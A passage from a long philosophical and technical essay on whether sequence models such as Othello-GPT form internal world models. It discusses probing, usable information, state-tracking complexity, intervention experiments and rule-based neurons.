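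The program that generated Othello-GPT's games had to store the position to choose legal moves. The network's board states carry information about that stored position through the transcripts, and training favoured those states because tracking the position lowered the penalty. On this account, then, they would represent the simulator's board, while the states of the twin network trained on the factory's log would represent lamps. The conceptual-role theorist declined to give this answer to the gloss argument.

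On a theory based on selection, premise 2 also counts against the sceptic. The sceptic says that a good predictor had to encode the board, so finding a board encoded in the model is unsurprising. But on this theory, the state has the function of tracking the board because doing so helps prediction. The more prediction depends on the board, the stronger the case that training selected the state for tracking it.

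Suppose, though, that the network has the colour of one disc wrong when that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal, and its prediction is still perfect. The network has made a mistake if the state's function is to track the disc, but not if its function is only to help rank the next token. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question about frogs, which snap at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves past. They disagree about whether the function of the frog's visual states is to detect flies or to detect small dark things. Evolution would have produced the same frog whichever of these we say it selected those states for.

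Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations and regard metaphysical worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided. I think this is partly reasonable. Describing the states as discs explains in a few words why editing one of them changes the predictions at several squares at once, whereas a description in terms of permitted tokens would have to list the changes position by position. But this won't satisfy a sceptic who thinks that reference has to be a fact and not merely the most economical description. I suspect that this is the main disagreement between the two sides, and more probing is unlikely to change either side's mind.

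Critics have also asked who does the selecting. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote for a philosophy blog, compares the network to an industrial controller, such as one that holds a temperature steady. Engineers tune its internal states too, because those states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases a human judges the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison without giving up much, since they say explicitly that a system can have states with content and still have no mind and no understanding of language. But then the content they offer is modest and need not amount to comprehension.

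On their account, the network's states are about discs if training favoured those states for what they conveyed about the discs, whether or not the network has a camera above the Othello board. Without that history, a camera would only give the network another set of patterns.

### Using a map and making one

Even if the board states represent a board, it is unclear how much ability we should credit to the network. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that a state has content and that the system reasons with it, then asks which abilities follow.

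Wu imagines two systems that share an accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding the shortest route. They give identical answers to every question about the map, including new ones. Both then receive reports on a new set of passages among the six places, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps reasoning correctly with the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, so a system that can use a map can't necessarily make one.

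The same distinction applies to Andrew Ng's claim that Othello-GPT shows language models building world models. Wu thinks the interventions are evidence that the model uses a board representation to predict moves, and that Ng's cautious wording is acceptable if he means only this. The training run is also evidence that training can produce such a representation. Neither result shows that the trained network could infer the rules of a different game from a few examples of play. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that may form new grounded states when it reads the complete rules of a new game in its prompt. Wu would count that as genuine acquisition from a description, but inferring the rules from observed play is a different ability and needs its own evidence.

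Gupta and Pruthi (2025) doubt that modeling a game's states amounts to understanding even that game. According to Wu, they use case studies to ask whether representing states and the transitions between them captures the insights that explain what happens. They can accept all of the numbered premises. They are arguing against optimists who reject the objection's conclusion and conclude instead that the network understands.

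In Othello, a disc in a corner can never change colour, because every line through a corner ends there and an opponent cannot get a disc on the far side. A network could track every disc correctly in every game without representing this general fact or the reason for it. Beckmann and Queloz allow for the same difference when they rank principled understanding above keeping track of the world. Their example of a network with principled understanding learned addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112. Wu reports that it trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and computed answers for unseen pairs by a method based on waves, which researchers confirmed by disabling parts of the computation. That is good evidence of a general procedure. A comparable finding for Othello would have to identify a state or computation that covers corners in general, and then show that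 the network uses it when choosing among legal moves. The version trained on random games would be a poor place to look, since no player in those games had any reason to want a corner.

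## Does being determined by the input make a state trivial or inevitable to encode?

Everyone in this dispute can accept that the moves and the rules determine an Othello board, but they disagree about what follows. One of the sceptic's complaints assumes that the board is trivial to derive from the moves, and another assumes that a network must work it out to predict accurately. These assumptions are in tension, and they need different evidence. The first depends on how hard the board is to compute, and the second on whether a network can predict accurately without it.

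### Information that a reader can use

The theorem behind the first complaint is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(S; X), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. If a network computes its activations Z from the input X alone, then for any state S

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X).

In *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper on how to interpret probe scores, Garg (2026) credits Pimentel and colleagues with pointing out in 2020 that, in probing, no representation holds more information about a target than the input it was computed from. In Othello, the input already holds all the information there is about the board, because someone who knows the moves and the rules can work out the board exactly.

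The inequality also applies to an untrained network, whose activations determine the board too, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies. The transcript, the untrained network and the trained one therefore all hold the same number of bits about the board. Because this measure is equal for all three, it can't show whether training achieved anything, so the inequality doesn't settle the question in the sceptic's favour.

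A one-bit cipher shows what the measure misses. Let the plaintext be one random bit and the key another, and let the ciphertext be 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The plaintext is then 0 when the ciphertext and key match and 1 when they differ, so together they carry one full bit of information about it. But no weighted sum of the two helps predict it. A positive weight on the ciphertext pushes the guess the right way when the key is 0 and the wrong way when the key is 1, so a linear probe can do no better than predict a probability of one half every time.

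Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for this gap in 2020, called usable information or V-information. One first fixes a family V of permitted predictors, which amounts to choosing a reader with limited abilities. Then

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X),

where H_V(S) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(S | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing it. (The penalty is the familiar minus logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.) With no limit on V this is ordinary mutual information. With V limited to linear probes, the ciphertext and key contain zero usable bits.

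If we add a third number, which is 1 when the ciphertext and the key are both 1 and 0 otherwise, the plaintext equals the ciphertext plus the key minus twice the new number. That is a weighted sum, so the usable information rises from zero bits to one. The new number is computed from the ciphertext and the key, so it adds no outside information, but it lets a weak reader recover the plaintext. The layers of a network can do this kind of computation too. A disc's colour in Othello resembles the plaintext because each flip reverses the effect of the next one.

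The drawback of the new measure is that "trivial" has no meaning until someone specifies a reader. A strong chess player can follow a game from the notation without a board, and for that person the transcript shows the position about as clearly as a diagram would. A sceptic can choose such a reader, but then the triviality comes from the reader's skill, and the dispute was about the network acquiring that skill.

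### A ball under five cups

Some states take much more work to compute than a single bit of cipher. Suppose five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps pairs of cups and calls out their positions: 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 5. The ball moves to 3, stays there, moves to 5 and comes back to 1. If the first call had been "1 and 2", the ball would have gone to 2, then to 4, and stayed there.

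The last three calls are the same in both versions but affect the ball differently, so a reader can't find the ball by giving each call a score and adding up the scores. Counting how often each call occurs doesn't work either, because "1 and 3" followed by "3 and 5" takes the ball from 1 to 5, while the same two calls in the opposite order leave it at 3.

A person can solve this by moving a finger along the cups one call at a time. A recurrent network works in roughly that way, updating one list of numbers after each token. A transformer, the design behind Othello-GPT and most current language models, instead uses a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the positions in the sequence at once, and its result at each position depends on what the layer below computed for that position and earlier ones. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer list of swaps gives the network more to process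 without giving it more successive steps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version of this puzzle to show how hard tracking the state can be. Tracking a ball through every possible list of swaps among five objects requires composing permutations of five things. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for a complexity class called NC¹, which means that every other problem in the class reduces to it. Roughly, NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class defined by circuits of fixed depth. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is the smaller class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can follow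 the ball through lists of every length. With three cups, circuits of fixed depth can solve the problem easily.

Merrill and colleagues prove the same for chess when each move is written as only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. From a suitable starting position, fixed series of moves can shuffle five pieces in any way, so anything that can track the pieces can also track the cups. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The position is a function of the moves in both notations, but whether a fixed-depth network can compute that function may depend on the notation.

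These results concern inputs of unlimited length, but an Othello game lasts at most 60 moves. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. With the paper's construction, 32 layers are enough to track any system with finitely many states over sequences of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Given the conjecture about TC⁰, the theory shows that an input can completely determine a state that a particular network cannot compute, so a determined state is not always trivial to encode, but it does not show that Othello-GPT's task was hard.

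Recent measurements also support this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes four grades of problems in which variables are assigned values, as in a computer program. In the easiest, each variable gets one value and keeps it. In the second, later values can replace earlier ones. In the third, a variable's new value can depend on its old one (x becomes x + 5). In the hardest, variables swap values, as in the cups example. Transformers with 275 million weights, trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, never fully learned the swaps even at those lengths. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet did learn them, and one version kept working at about ten times the training length.

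The same benchmark includes four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the two easier grades, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell to chance as the problems grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, even though the text determined every answer.

Proofs about what an architecture can express do not establish what it will learn. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks that look almost alike, one built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the other from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalize to longer sequences much better on one task than on the other, and existing theory had not explained why.

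Some researchers think a test is worth running because the input fixes the state. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses chess because the starting position is fixed, all the moves are visible and there is no noise. If a network gets the position wrong, it probably failed to combine the moves correctly.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the state is still a function of form, however hard it is to compute. That is premise 3, and the difficulty of the computation doesn't count against it. But the "merely" in "merely a function of the input" was supposed to suggest that the network had no work to do. Without that suggestion, the sceptic has to explain why difficult computations on form count for no more than copying.

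### When a predictor has to tell two histories apart

The best argument for premise 2 comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two histories count as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem is that the smallest finite machine that can distinguish legal sequences from illegal ones has exactly one internal state for each class of equivalent histories.

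If a machine is in the same internal state after two histories, it will treat every continuation of them alike. So if some continuation is legal after one history and illegal after the other, the machine must get one of the two cases wrong. In Othello, C4 is legal after D3, C3 but not after D3, E3, so a machine that never makes mistakes has to be in different states after those two sequences. It can be in the same state after D3, C3, C4 and after C4, C3, D3, because both lead to the same board.

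A sceptic can legitimately cite this proof, but it proves a much weaker claim than premise 2.

Predicting legal moves requires a machine to keep only those differences between positions that can still affect which moves are legal. Once an Othello board is full, no move is legal, so all full boards are equivalent for this task. A machine could therefore predict legal moves correctly throughout every game without encoding who won.

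The theorem also doesn't specify a format for the states. The machine's states are only labels, and the machine would be just as correct if they were numbered in an arbitrary order. A linear probe for the disc on D4 would then find nothing, because positions with a white disc there would be scattered throughout the numbering. Experiments showing that weighted sums recover the board square by square therefore establish something the theorem does not imply.

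The difficulty is worse for transformers, which can access the whole transcript again at every move. The theorem requires only that histories with different futures put the network into different internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets this requirement, because it maps every history to a different internal state. So before training began, the network already had the property that Myhill and Nerode showed to be unavoidable, and that property can hardly explain why a simple probe can recover the board after training.

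### Nearly perfect prediction without a board

Predicting single moves requires even less, only the set of legal next moves at each step. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a network that gets this set exactly right after every possible history has recovered all the rules. A network that almost always gets it right may not have.

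Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board. Yet if the grid has 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all states. Two different boards can also have the same legal moves for a long time. In one pair the researchers show, the shortest continuation that distinguishes the boards has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

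They therefore tested networks on longer continuations. The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned journeys between points on the map into lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One set of journeys followed shortest routes, another followed shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (a stand-in for traffic), and a third wandered at random. All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

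The new tests follow Myhill and Nerode closely. The first takes two routes that have reached the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The second test takes routes to different places and counts how many of the shortest distinguishing continuations the network gets right. The experimenters also replaced some of each network's chosen moves with random legal ones to see whether it could recover. They ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

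| Training data | Same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random journeys | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

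Vafa, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the network trained on random journeys. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A few errors would not explain this, because when they added errors to correct journeys at the network's own rate, the map reconstructed from those journeys was much closer to the real one.

Two networks that predicted equally well would refute the necessity argument if only one of them encoded the state, and the two Othello networks come close to being such a pair. They score similarly on the usual tests, but only the one trained on random games treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike. A defender can answer that the detours showed the championship network predicts poorly outside the kind of game strong players play, so premise 2 never applied to it. That reply is fair,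 but it limits the premise to networks that predict well on every legal history, and few networks trained on human data would qualify.

These tests also measure only a network's outputs. For the Manhattan networks, a probe usually found the right intersection, yet the network's predictions depended on the route taken to reach it. So a state can be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it consistently. A sceptic who says that good prediction guarantees a coherent world model is claiming too much, and a successful probe doesn't establish one either.

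### What a trained network carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) approach the question by teaching a trained network a small new task in which the answer depends only on the state, then testing how it generalizes to new cases. If it generalizes based on the board, it should give the same answer for any two transcripts that lead to the same board.

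For Othello, they made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and in each dataset they randomly labeled each board 0 or 1. They trained a separate copy of the network further on each dataset and compared its answers on other transcripts. The transcripts were all ten-move openings that used the same moves in different orders, so the network could not succeed just by tracking which squares had been played. One score measures how far the network gives the same answer for the same board, and another measures how far it gives different answers for different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess.

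The Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it scored only 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Four other network designs did improve on the first score after training on games, but all five designs were worse at telling two boards apart when the boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on such pairs and 0.625 on the rest. In a related experiment, a network trained further to output the full board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, so it had kept enough of the board for its original task.

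This fits the suspicion that training on next moves favours encoding the set of legal moves over the board itself. However, the random labels may make the test harsher than it looks. Each board is labelled independently, so two boards that differ by one disc have different labels half the time. A network that represented the board square by square might reasonably predict the same label for both, and would score lower as a result. Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to look alike, which could explain part of the gap.

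In the same paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues also found evidence on the other side when they set the networks tasks more naturally related to the board, such as saying whether black or white has more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy on that task, while one that started from scratch reached 75.4%. When the task was to say whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Learning to predict moves evidently taught the network something useful about where the discs are, even if it did not produce a clean representation of each board.

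Their results on planets are harder to dismiss. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. In these simulations, the next position depends on the masses and on the planets' relative positions and velocities. When they trained the network further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them a cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law all five times.

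### How networks compose swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether a network that has to produce the state does so in the obvious way, by updating a record after each move. They used the cups problem in its general form. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and trained language models to output the arrangement after every step. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights.

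To see how the models did it, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer and used patching, a form of intervention. They ran a model on a sequence whose first permutation they had changed, then overwrote part of its activations with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the overwritten part mattered to the model's computation.

They found no sign of step-by-step updating. Some models instead combined the permutations in a tree. With eight swaps, the first layer combines each swap with the one before it, the second joins these pairs into runs of four, and the third joins the fours into a run of eight. After the second layer, the activations at the eighth swap represent what swaps five to eight would do to any arrangement of the cups, but not yet where the ball is.

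Other models began with a shortcut. Any arrangement of five objects takes either an even or an odd number of swaps to reach, so tracking this parity rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements. These models computed the parity first, then identified the arrangement among the remaining 60 by a procedure like the tree. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. The tree models generally performed better on longer sequences, though the performance of both kinds fell steeply past a certain length. Li, Guo and Andreas warn that their evidence is consistent with these two methods but doesn't prove that the models use exactly them.

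The final arrangement appears in the activations, but in this case that was inevitable because the researchers trained the models to output it. The training did not require the models to keep the running record that "tracking the state" suggests. Someone who probed a middle layer after a long sequence would find no arrangement, even though the model would still answer correctly.

### Conditions for a world model worth reporting

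The "learned" and "emergent" conditions of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg help separate such cases. A network computes its activations Z = f₁(X) from the input X and its output Y = f₂(Z) from those activations, and a simple function g recovers the world model from Z.

The model is "learned" if no comparably simple function h of the input satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). This condition rules out some results that look impressive at first. Suppose an experimenter records only the angle of a swinging pendulum at regular intervals and trains a network to predict the next reading. The network's activations turn out to contain a smooth copy of the pendulum's full state, including its speed. By Takens's theorem, five successive readings typically form such a copy already, because the state has two dimensions and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network may simply be storing the last few readings. Whether the maps recovered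 from language models meet this condition is a separate dispute.

The comparison has to account for size, because a long input may give a linear function many more numbers to work with than a layer of activations does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest passing the input through a random function into a space the size of Z as a control. If a simple readout works as well from there, the network's own computation contributed little.

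The "emergent" condition replaces the input with the output and requires that no comparably simple h satisfy h(f₂(z)) = g(z). The models that composed permutations fail this condition because their output is the state, so the inevitability complaint is right about them. An Othello board should pass because different boards can share the same legal moves, so no function of the legal moves alone can determine the board.

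A third condition is that the network uses the state, which interventions can test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call an internal model "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. Their example is a unit that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews. The researchers who discovered it made the network write negative reviews by fixing the unit at 0 and positive ones by fixing it at 1. The unit was only a partial cause because it did not determine which character came next. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model causally complete if it determines the whole output, and they expect to find such models in small artificial tasks but not in something like ChatGPT.

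"Learned" is a yes-or-no condition, and real probe scores fall somewhere in between. Garg offers a way to grade them. The floor is the best score a probe could get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best anyone could get from all of it, which the data-processing inequality makes a true upper limit. What matters is how much of the distance between the two a probe covers:

(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

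With a ceiling of 1, a score of 0.6 covers 60% of the distance from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0, but only 20% if the floor is 0.5. Garg calculated this share for transformers that pooled the results of several noisy studies. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the distance covered rose from 78% to 82%. Judged by the score alone, the representation would seem to have got worse.

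When the input determines the state, as in Othello, a probe can in principle recover it perfectly. What we can conclude from a probe's score then depends on how much of the board one could guess from simple facts, such as which squares the transcript mentions.

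## What experiments on Othello, chess and programs found

Before looking for a board representation in Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues checked whether the network had memorised its games, since it could then choose legal moves without tracking the board. They trained a fresh copy on 20 million games in which Black never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. They then tested the copy on sequences it had not seen. Its top-ranked move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the copy trained on every opening. Li and colleagues concede that some boards in the test may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves and so was never given boards to memorise.

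Another copy was trained on games between human players, of which only about 140,000 were found. Its moves were illegal 5.17% of the time.

### The first probes

To test whether the probes themselves were computing the board state, Li and colleagues also ran them on a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe misclassified at its best layer. A probe that always output "empty" would misclassify 47% of squares.

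| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an untrained network's activations almost surely determine the moves, so those activations can serve as a bare record of the game. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced its error by about one percentage point on the untrained network and by almost nineteen on the network trained on random games. The probe evidently could not compute the board from just any record of the moves.

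One weakness of this control is that random weights may scramble the record of moves, and training might tidy it just enough for a probe to finish working out the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives this caution about these probes. The linear probes, which can compute little themselves, did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear in some essential way.

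### Whose disc it is

Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same trained network but made the change of labels that Mitchell recounts, with "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. In the opening D3, C3, C4, the disc on D3 stays black throughout, but its label goes from "yours" to "mine" and back to "yours" as the turn passes. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe using "black" and "white".

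The one-bit cipher, which no weighted sum could decode, explains the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Colour is therefore the plaintext, ownership is the ciphertext and the turn is the key. A linear probe for colour must fail even if the network encodes the owner of every disc perfectly, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine ownership with the turn to compute colour.

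The relative labels also suit the task. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, draw only on one player's moves. They take the episode as a warning to researchers against projecting their preconceptions onto a network.

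Linear probes also revealed some of the model's intermediate computation. After the first layer's attention heads have run, a linear probe already separates empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Colour takes more layers, with the mine/yours probe's accuracy rising from 90.9% at the first layer tested to 99% at the fifth. Another linear probe can identify which discs the latest move turned over, which the transcript never records.

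### A board on which no disc ever turns

A score of 99.6% is less conclusive than it sounds because much of an Othello board is easy to guess. To measure how much, Garg computed baseline scores for the same network in October 2026, using simple facts about each square.

| Facts about the square | Floor for black/white/empty |
|---|---|
| Its position and the number of moves so far | 0.62 |
| Also whether it was among the last four moves, whose move that was, and how far it lies from the latest move | 0.66 |
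| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 |

The last baseline assigns each disc the color it had when placed and ignores flips. After Black plays D3, it still labels D4 white, although that disc is now black. White's C3 flips the disc back, so the label is correct by luck until Black's C4 flips it again. Flips don't affect empty squares, so the baseline labels all of them correctly, and they make up a little under half the squares in Garg's sample. It is correct on 64% of occupied squares, which brings its overall accuracy to about 80%.

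Garg then trained new probes on 1,000 random games, taking eight positions from each, and compared their scores with the placement floor.

| Labels and probe | Probe score | Placement floor | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

One version of the objection is that the recovered board is a surface fact about the moves, which anybody could get by noting who played where. This is correct for the linear black/white probe, which scores below the 0.81 floor set by that method and so gives no evidence that the network has worked out a single flip. The objection is wrong for the mine/theirs probe. The gap between 0.81 and 1 is the effect of the flips, and this probe closes nearly all of it using only a weighted sum, so the network must have already computed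 most of that effect.

The same calculation does not weaken premise 3, that a function of form is still form. Garg can set the ceiling at exactly 1 only because the moves and the rules determine the board, so even the score of 0.99 measures how well the activations encode a function of the input.

Garg's figures for the probes are, if anything, too low, because each probe was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. This affected the nonlinear black/white probe most. Li and colleagues' original version of that probe, with its error of 1.7%, would cover roughly 90% of the same gap.

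The floor may also be too low, which would overstate the network's result. It is calculated for each square separately, and a floor that also took into account who had played on the neighbouring squares could predict many of the flips. Garg acknowledges that such a floor would be higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Even with a floor of 0.95, the mine/theirs probe would cover about 70% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The same method gives less support to some published claims about geography, where the spelling of place names accounts for a good part of the score.

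### Boards that no game can reach

Neither a probe nor a floor can show that the network uses its board. Li and colleagues tested this with 2,000 edits, each changing one disc in the network's activations. They counted an error whenever the network ranked an illegal move among the legal ones or left out a legal move, judging legality by the edited board. In half the cases, legal play could have produced the edited board. In those cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit, compared with 2.68 when its activations were left alone and it was still predicting for the old board.

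In the other half, no sequence of legal moves leads to the edited board. Errors still fell, from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had passed through such a position, so the network can hardly have been recalling what usually comes next. These cases also count somewhat against the idea that the board is only a way of describing the transcript, because the transcript determines one board, the activations now encode another, and the predictions follow the activations. A sceptic can fairly answer that the second board is there only because the experimenter put it there.

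Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps. Nanda and colleagues simplified this by adding a single vector at each layer, in the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Baldwin (2024) independently replicated the work in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also achieved almost perfect edits with linear probes.

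Edits can also show which squares matter to a move. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

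Nanda and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT relies less on its board late in the game. They applied the network's final readout to every layer to see how early its list of legal moves became correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the list was often correct in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Yet when they edited boards from this half of the game, errors still fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network seems to have two ways of working out the legal moves.

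### Seven more networks

All of these results came from one small model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 to models with seven billion weights, on the same two collections of games. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on the human games, the models did so between 3.3% and 13.7% of the time. Pretraining on human language did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. A GPT-2 already trained on English made illegal moves 13.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for one that started untrained.

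The models were worse at producing two moves in a row. Those trained on random games failed in 2.8% to 6.2% of attempts, and those trained on human games failed in 21.9% to 37.2%.

Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental patterns, so they tested for an internal board in another way. They ran two networks on the same games and looked for a linear map from one network's activations to the other's. Søgaard had proposed this kind of alignment in 2023 for linking words to the world. The aligned activations had similarity scores between 72.6% and 97.2% when the method started without matched examples. They present this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes had given, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller.

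The alignment scores are weak evidence that the networks represent the board, because they only compare networks with one another. Two networks that each kept a plain list of the moves would probably align as well. The networks in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games, they still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. An accurate representation of the board therefore cannot explain much of their similarity. Of the replication's results, only the legal-move rates are useful.

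*From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) adds further direct confirmation. It reports that a linear mine/theirs probe classifies 99.4% of squares correctly over 1,000 new games, and that accuracy is almost the same at each of the last three layers. Other work, such as *MetaOthello* (2026), studies variants of Othello with altered rules.

### How eight layers turn the discs

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board move by move over a whole game. Nanda and colleagues make this point about their probe for newly flipped discs, because its results might otherwise suggest that the network applies the latest flips to the previous board.

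The model instead seems to use less elegant rules. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a neuron (one of 2,048 small units in each layer that respond to particular patterns) that roughly follows this rule: if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 tends to enclose the discs beside it. But if all three discs belong to the opponent and E4 is empty, A4 encloses nothing in that row and the rule gives the wrong answer, which other neurons then have to correct. The rule also applies only to that stretch of the board.

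Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for rules that describe when each neuron is active. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the board, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule requires an empty square, then an opposing disc, then a friendly disc along one line, which makes a move to the empty square legal.

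They then switched off the neurons for one such line and tested positions where only that line made the move legal. As a control, they used positions where the same move was legal along a different line. When squares near the centre were excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the test positions and 8% of the controls. So the neurons do what their flowcharts describe. But in most of the test positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they have missed. They cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

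This partly supports Melanie Mitchell's suspicion of a "bag of heuristics", but a network can have both heuristics and a board. Local rules build the board in the earlier layers, and the neuron that responds to A4 contributes to this. Other local rules use the board in the later layers. The flowcharts for layer 5, for example, depend on the state of the squares, and Singh and colleagues found that they work about equally well with the true board or with the one that probes read from the activations.

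Each rule captures little about Othello, but that is weak grounds for scepticism, because the same is true of the individual steps in almost any computation. The finding does count against the idea that the network learned one compact rule for flipping and applies it everywhere. Researchers are still looking for more general structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the observation that squares and colours are separate concepts, a distinction that using a separate probe for each square does not capture.

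### Deleting a chess piece

Nanda and colleagues had little success applying their methods to the Othello network trained on human games. It was therefore unclear whether a network needed enormous amounts of artificial data to form a usable representation of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human Othello games, and turned to chess, where billions of human games are available online. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million of them, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The networks read ordinary chess notation one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and in a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

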